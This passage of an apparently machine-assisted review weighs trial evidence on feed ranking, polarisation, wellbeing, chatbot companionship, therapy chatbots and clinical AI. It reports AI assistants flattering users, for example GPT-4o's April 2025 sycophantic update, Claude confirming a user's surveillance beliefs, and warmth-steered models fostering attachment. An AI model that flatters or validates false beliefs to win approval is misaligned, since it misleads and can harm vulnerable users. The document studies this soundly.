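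All three estimates for affective polarisation were smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03, which is precise for a social experiment. But affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations in forty years, or a little under 0.03 a year, so these experiments could have missed an effect as large as a typical year's increase. This doesn't show that feeds caused the increase, which began long before they existed.

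The researchers had other explanations for the lack of change. Three months may be too short, most of what people see on Facebook isn't political, and it is hard to change anyone's mind about a party during an election campaign. Participants on the chronological feed also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Milli and colleagues, who measured Twitter users' reactions to single tweets, add that experiments of this kind cannot detect how ranking changes what people decide to post.

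Facebook showed its invitation to 14.6 million users, and only 1.3% of them agreed to take part. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population of users, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In September 2024, five social scientists criticised the chronological-feed experiment in a letter to *Science*, which had published it. They objected that the paper had not taken into account 63 temporary emergency changes Meta had made to Facebook's ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). The letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these changes had reduced the amount of misinformation in the ranked feed.

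Suppose, for example, that misinformation normally makes up 5% of posts in the ranked feed and 4% in a chronological feed. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3%, an experiment run while they are in place will show more misinformation in the chronological feed, although that feed normally has less.

Random assignment kept the comparison fair, but the baseline was an unusually clean version of Facebook. This most affects the finding about untrustworthy sources, which may not apply to the feed before or after the emergency. It affects the null results for attitudes less directly, but they too come from comparing a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta was trying to make less harmful.

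Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the journal's editor that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes, although Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been open about them. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but warned that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. An auditor therefore needs a log of changes to the baseline as well as to the version under test.

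### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week trial on X in 2023 was effectively two experiments. Of the 4,965 people who finished it, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and the researchers asked about half of them to switch to the algorithmic feed. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and the researchers asked about half of them to switch to the chronological feed. In each experiment, the comparison group kept its original feed.

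The table shows the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
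| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

People who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. The change appeared to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to be sure.

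To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen under each setting. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

Removing ranking may have changed little in the Meta experiments because ranking had already influenced users, not because it has little influence on political views, as was usually concluded. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for the asymmetry on X, that people go on following accounts they found through the algorithm, suggests this reading. Those who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, and by the end even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people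 who had never switched. Facebook and Instagram users had also had ranked feeds for years before the 2020 experiments, so removing the ranking could not show how it had already affected them.

The half of the trial that tested switching off had three times as many people as the other half, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. On the combined measure of political attitudes, the estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, of about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12.

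The asymmetry may arise because people who had chosen a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but only a trial that randomly assigned feeds to people opening their first account could settle whether this explains it.

The other reason is that the explanation fits policy views much better than affective polarisation. Switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation either, so there was no lasting effect on it that the second experiment could have failed to detect. The X results therefore weaken the claim that ranking does not affect people's opinions, but they give no reason to think that the Meta experiments failed to detect a large effect on how people feel about the other party.

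A political shift to the right is not in itself a harm or a benefit, since a conservative and a liberal auditor would score it in opposite directions.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The Meta experiments changed broad features of the feed, such as the order of posts or the politics of their sources. Research on showing people more content from the other party had already found both increases and decreases in polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of a more specific feature, posts that express hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms.

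As people browsed X, a language model identified such posts and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed, leaving everything else as X's algorithm had arranged it. Stray and colleagues report that after ten days, moving the posts down had reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 points on the 100-point thermometer. Affective polarisation usually rises nationally by 0.6 points a year, so the reduction would undo about three and a half years of that increase.

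The comparison with national trends makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence supports. Ten days is long enough to show that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but not whether the effect would last a few months. Still, a platform could make this change to its feed without removing any posts.

### Five alternative rankings for six months

Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reported in March 2026, addressed the question of duration. Researchers submitted designs for a better feed, expert judges chose three, and the organisers added two of their own. The trial then compared each design with the ranking that Facebook, X and Reddit already used, from the autumn of 2024 until early 2025:

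- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did this and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that cut across party lines, such as a conservative defending a liberal position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
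- *Add News* inserted stories that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

The five designs reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points. Only two designs had significant effects individually. *Add News* reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced it by 0.042. The design that rewarded constructive posts without moving hostile ones down did not reduce polarisation significantly, although the difference between it and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* could have been chance.

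Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which an auditor may not want to count as an improvement. Participants also became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is a better sign. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, or knowledge of the news. The result for news knowledge is surprising, because one group had extra news in its feed for months.

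The new rankings had little effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. On an average day, participants spent 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best possible for holding attention. It also suggests that a feed can be less divisive without losing its audience, though this isn't guaranteed, since *Diverse Approval* reduced time on the site.

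The researchers also asked participants whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience, or seen something bad for the world. The combined score worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of this, with falls of 0.068 and 0.064. Both added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which may have displaced posts that people valued. News is also often unpleasant, and people may dislike reading posts that contradict what they expect. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did not significantly worsen the score and still reduced polarisation, which makes it the most promising of the five.

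The researchers found no significant change in well-being, which they measured with five statements such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' 2026 trial, by contrast, hiding toxic posts worsened anxiety and depression. One difference is that their filter removed posts completely, whereas this design left them further down the page. That may explain the different results, but this is a guess, and a company considering either approach would do well to test how both affect people's mood first.

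The researchers named ten primary outcomes in advance and reported significant changes in three. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%, but three would be unusual. The fall in polarisation was significant only at the 5% level, while the worsening in people's reported experiences was significant at the stricter 1% level. All five designs moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, but less so than if they had been five separate trials, because they shared a control group. The last survey drew less than a third of the roughly 12,000 responses the plan had allowed for.

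### Do these results contradict each other?

The results of these experiments are closer together than the headlines, which have tended to say that algorithms either do or don't polarise people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly the smallest that the Meta experiments could detect. The trial on X was a little less precise. For people who switched the algorithm on, its estimate for partisanship and affective polarisation has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. The earlier null results therefore don't rule out the effect that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later found.

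The interventions also differed in kind. A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking without replacing it with anything better, so its failure to reduce polarisation shows little about what a ranking designed for that purpose could do. Three other experiments suggest that changing what people read can have a small effect. The reduction was 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 1.5 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and just under 1 in an earlier trial that asked people to subscribe to news from the other side. A review of other attempts to reduce polarisation found an average reduction of 5.4 points, but most of those were one-off exercises whose effects may fade, whereas a ranking can run every day for everyone.

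Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted their rankings, partly because creators would have a reason to write calmer posts. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the software rates as compassionate.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

The strongest evidence about mood comes from trials in which people stopped using a product. In Allcott and colleagues' trial before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which would be hard to notice.

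The improvement varied by age and sex. On Facebook, it came mainly from people over 35, and on Instagram, from women under 25. Neither pattern came from a planned analysis. The participants were adults, so the results don't show whether teenagers would benefit.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that quitting Facebook also reduced political polarisation in a 2018 trial and reported support for Trump in a 2020 trial, though the fall in support was too small to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. The 2018 result depends heavily on how polarisation is measured. The index fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but it included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect is half as large and not statistically significant. The 2018 trial found no clear change in feelings towards the parties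 themselves.

People who leave Facebook may feel better but know less about politics. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a later experiment by other researchers, reports both effects and little benefit from giving people information. Meta ran its own study of people quitting, Project Mercury, but did not publish it.

### The ranking and the product

Someone who leaves Facebook gives up much more than its ranking, so these results shouldn't be combined into one verdict on "the algorithm". The X trial gives some idea of how much the ranking contributes. When people switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, low well-being changed by 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.05). The switch is therefore unlikely to have improved well-being as much as leaving Facebook did, although the two trials used different platforms and questions.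 A law that gave everyone a chronological feed might do little for people's mood, even if social media as a whole was making them slightly unhappy.

Ranking clearly affects how people use a product. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, and Luo and colleagues' celebrity bedtime clips increased late-night viewing. The effects on how people feel are smaller and less certain. For short-video apps, the evidence is also indirect, because none of these large trials of mood or polarisation tested TikTok or a similar app.

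The final table separates the two kinds of evidence. "High" confidence means that large samples gave a precise answer for the platform and period studied. "Moderate" means that one good trial, or several weaker ones, support the result. "Low" means that the finding was exploratory, imprecise or unreplicated. Effect sizes are in standard deviations (SD) unless the table gives another unit.

| Change | Outcome | Direction | Size | Confidence |
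|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking only** | | | | |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Time on the platform | Down | Substantial | High |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Affective polarisation | No change detected | Below 0.03 SD | High for a large effect, low for a small one |
| Reshares removed on Facebook | Knowledge of the news | Down | 0.07 SD | Moderate |
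| Algorithm switched on, X | Political attitudes | More conservative | 0.12 SD | Moderate |
| Algorithm switched off, X | Political attitudes | No change detected | 0.02 SD | Moderate |
| Algorithm switched on or off, X | Well-being | No change detected | 0.01 to 0.03 SD | Low |
| Hostile posts moved down, X | Affective polarisation | Down | 2.1 points in 100 | Moderate for ten days, low for longer |
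| Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Affective polarisation | Down | 0.03 SD, or 1.5 points in 100 | Moderate |
| Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Reported experiences | Worse | 0.04 SD | Moderate |
| Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Well-being | No change detected | Not significant | Low |
| Toxic posts hidden, three platforms | Anxiety and depression | Worse | 0.15 SD | Low |
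| **Whole product** | | | | |
| Leaving Facebook for six weeks | Mood | Better | 0.06 SD | Moderate |
| Leaving Instagram for six weeks | Mood | Better | 0.04 SD | Moderate |
| Leaving either platform | Mood, by age and sex | Better mainly for over-35s (Facebook) and women under 25 (Instagram) | Varies by group | Low |
| Leaving Facebook | Political knowledge | Down | Varies by trial | Moderate |

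## Chat assistants and companions

None of those experiments tested chat assistants, which many people now use for company as well as work. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of this group had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and few had used a product designed for companionship.

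### How approval gets into a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT's models. A model first learns from a large body of text, then from examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies to a prompt, and the training software scores them and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

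Suppose a user asks what the assistant thinks of her plan to leave her job and open a café. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance.

score = quality + w × P(thumbs-up)

If w is 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.78, but if w is 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. The order reverses at 0.5, and the engineers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether w is above that value.

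Developers also commonly train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its predictions to score replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the data used to train such models capture short-term preferences.

Approval can also influence the choice between finished versions. In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company that always keeps the version with more approval or use will move its product toward getting more of them, even if neither is part of the training score. A retention target has the same effect, and companies that sell companions by subscription have an obvious reason to set one.

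A chatbot can produce flattery on demand about whatever the user has just said, whereas a feed can only promote an angry post if someone has written it. Engineers can change a feed's weights directly, but in a chatbot they are harder to undo because training builds their effects into the model, where they can influence replies on every subject. Auditors also have no equivalent of the chronological feed to use as a baseline, because a chatbot without any training on people's judgements would hardly be a usable product. They have to compare the chatbot with another version of it, another source of help, or no chatbot.

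### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably made this worse, since they can favour agreeable replies. Memory also contributed in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

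The tests before release had given little warning. Results generally looked good on the offline tests, which score a model's replies on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in the comparison test seemed to like it.

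Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease, which it later described as the wrong call.

The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

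OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the comparison test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

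These changes make OpenAI more likely to catch the same fault again, but it would still judge the assistant mainly by its replies and by what users think of it. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy for benefit than a thumbs-up, but a user convinced of a conspiracy theory by a chatbot may stay satisfied for years.

An auditor could have measured benefit by tracking different outcomes in the comparison test OpenAI was already running. A few weeks later, the auditor could have asked people in both groups whether they had acted on the assistant's advice, what had happened, and whether they would do it again. People who had discussed a quarrel could have reported whether they were still speaking to the other person. The auditor would also have counted severe outcomes, such as mental health crises.

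ChatGPT had enough users for a survey to detect even a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 harm. That would have required 470,000 people, less than 0.1% of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week. Getting them to answer would have been harder. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the first large trial of chatbot use and loneliness, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

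People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day talking to the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for the text group. But when the researchers adjusted for time spent, both voice groups ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. The effects were small, with coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

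The adjustment makes this result hard to interpret. The voices led people to talk longer, so the adjusted comparison leaves out any effect they had through longer conversations. It also compares people who chose to talk for the same amount of time under different conditions, and they may differ in other ways. An auditor deciding whether to recommend the engaging voice would also want the unadjusted difference between the groups.

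People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjustment for their earlier scores. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse.

Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues warn that they can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. The trial can help a company choose between versions of ChatGPT, but it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without ChatGPT. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so their results would miss any increase in the first few days.

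### Assistants that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested a more specific feature, how much a model seeks a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to this behaviour. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting the pattern, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

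The 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings are in points out of 100, and health is in standard deviations (SD).

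| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, whole month | No significant difference |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

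A company that compared these versions after one conversation would have chosen a warm one. Over the month, people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased, especially with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking something and wanting it, a distinction from addiction research.

Appeal and attachment were both highest at a warmth of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The median for 2025 was 0.28, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

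About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an estimated one more person shows this pattern. Among people who also discuss emotional topics, the estimate is one more for every 11. The pattern is an early sign of possible dependence but far from a diagnosis. Some people's ratings would move this way by chance, so the difference between groups is more informative than the 23%.

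The results for health are precise enough to rule out a large average effect of warmth over a month, good or bad. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a second trial who had just one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off after the month, while the political group had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

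Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations slightly reduced emotional dependence compared with a free choice of topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with conversations about politics. The studies also used different measures. Neither found that a month of talking about personal matters made people better off than the comparison topics did.

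Both trials also required only a few minutes of use a day, and 71.5% of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app. Regular users may respond differently. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) surveyed users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who reported feeling closer to it than to a close friend, with only a close family member ranking higher. These users also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been unusually isolated. Replika might comfort isolated people, or it might discourage them from contacting others.

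A trial with a comparison group that does not use a chatbot could help tell these apart. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. Word games control for the daily routine of taking part in a study, but they are only one of the things a lonely person might do instead of using a chatbot.

### What conversation logs can show

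Chat logs record real use, including long and troubled conversations that researchers could not ethically assign to anyone. Sharma and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its academic partners, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values.

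About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 such conversations daily. The most common mechanism was agreement with what the user already believed. In some conversations, Claude confirmed that a user was the victim of organised surveillance, and the user's theory then became more elaborate.

The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations would therefore be a poor measure of the risk to someone who uses Claude mainly for advice about her marriage.

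Some logs contained signs that harm had occurred. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Others had ended relationships or lost money after adopting a false belief, and most of them still believed it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where the signs of harm usually included regret. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode and suggests that the problem is not limited to one company. The researchers also found that a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave higher scores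 to replies with more potential for this kind of harm.

These percentages are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The software's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Even a low error rate can also make many of the flagged cases wrong when the event is rare. In a million conversations, the software would label 760 as severe distortions of belief. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 500 of those 760 would be mistakes.

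Chat logs also lack a comparison group, and better software would not solve that. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner's behaviour is abusive, and the assistant tells her that it is and that she should leave. Sharma and colleagues would count this as a possible distortion of her judgement, because the assistant gave a verdict without helping her work out what she valued. If the partner was dangerous, the reply may have helped her a great deal. Without the assistant, she might have asked a friend who said the same, or asked nobody. An auditor cannot tell from the log which would have happened, and the log usually ends before the outcome is known.

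Logs are still useful for finding where problems occur, what they look like and whether they are becoming more common, though trends should be interpreted carefully. The share of rated conversations with these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started leaving ratings. Randomly assigning users to two model versions, and linking a follow-up survey to the logs, would separate the effect of a model change from the other two explanations.

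Surveys without a comparison group have a similar weakness. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans aged 18 to 24 in a study published in November 2026 had used a chatbot for help with their mental health. According to 24tv.ua's *Молодежь все чаще обращается к ИИ вместо психологов*, recent users had 2.29 times the odds of reporting clinically significant symptoms of depression. But depressed people have more reason to seek help, so this doesn't show that chatbots cause depression. Users were also more likely to turn to friends and family, which is some evidence that chatbots don't simply replace that support.

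### Trials of therapy chatbots

Developers design therapy chatbots to treat a problem, and researchers usually test the chatbots on people who have it. These trials are more likely to show a benefit than trials on the general population, where many people have few symptoms to reduce.

VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot, from Dartmouth College, as the first chatbot of its kind to show clinical results in a published trial. Unlike older therapy chatbots, it uses generative AI to write its replies. *The Digital Mirror* reports that the trial, by Heinz and colleagues, lasted a month and included 210 people. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

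A waiting list is a fair baseline for the many people who would otherwise get no treatment, but it can't show whether the chatbot's conversation caused any improvement. People with a new treatment may improve because they expect to, or because they set aside time each day to think about their problems, and a self-help book could provide some of the same benefit.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants in total. The chatbots delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Five trials compared the chatbots with a book or e-book, three with a waiting list and two with usual care. The chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62), which would give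 the average user milder symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group. They had no clear effect on anxiety.

This is the best evidence of benefit in this section, but most of it concerns an older technology. Eight of the ten chatbots selected their replies from a prepared set, and only two generated them. The researchers searched again in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria.

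A review of 20 trials of generative chatbots, reported in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), found a smaller effect. The chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41), but a more cautious calculation widened the interval to include no effect. The estimated reduction in anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations, which was also compatible with no effect. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports a null result for a health chatbot used around the time of childbirth.

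Yesil concludes that health services should not deploy these chatbots on their own. That is reasonable for a service choosing between a chatbot and a therapist, or between an expensive chatbot and a cheaper scripted one. But even a small improvement could be worthwhile for a person who would otherwise wait six months, if the chatbot is safe.

The trials provide little evidence about harm. Yesil notes that they reported little on safety and rarely followed people for more than three months. Most are also too small to detect rare harm. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, there would be an 81% chance of no such case occurring in a trial the size of Therabot's, even if all 210 participants used the chatbot.

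## Tools for doctors, students and programmers

A therapy chatbot is easier to audit than a companion chatbot because nearly everyone agrees that a depressed person should become less depressed. Tools for doctors, students and programmers have agreed aims too. A patient should get well, a pupil should learn algebra, and a programmer should produce working software that somebody uses. But developers often report intermediate results, such as how often a tool reads a scan correctly or how much code it writes.

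### From a correct reading to a healthier patient

A medical tool improves a patient's health only if it is right where the clinician would have been wrong, the clinician acts on it, and the resulting change matters to the patient. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 people and its clinicians make mistakes with 100 of them. A tool spots 80 of the mistakes and the clinicians correct 40 of those, but 36 of the 40 patients would have recovered anyway, so the tool makes four people healthier.

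The second step can also fail when patients use AI themselves. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points out something in an image. The largest trial in either area, MASAI, randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

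Its main outcome was interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results. The table combines its figures with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

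| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. Even so, ecancer reported it as a reduction that AI had caused. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI is not much worse by this measure. It may be better, with about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,700 women screened.

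Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily benefit the women screened. Radiologists with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI the other 65 would probably have gone unnoticed for those two years. Some might have turned up at a later screening, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused any trouble, and those women had treatment they didn't need. The share of cancers found at screening would rise in both cases.

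An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra detections suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because if AI only found cancers sooner, the number found in the comparison group should catch up.

The AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which already helps the health service. In a country short of radiologists, a result that is no worse for patients may be enough to justify the software. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, so another country couldn't assume it would get the same result.

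### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Advice on a whole consultation affects the patient's health less directly than a mark on an image does. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can ignore, and red for a warning the officer has to acknowledge.

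Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment when officers had the tool. Every officer who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

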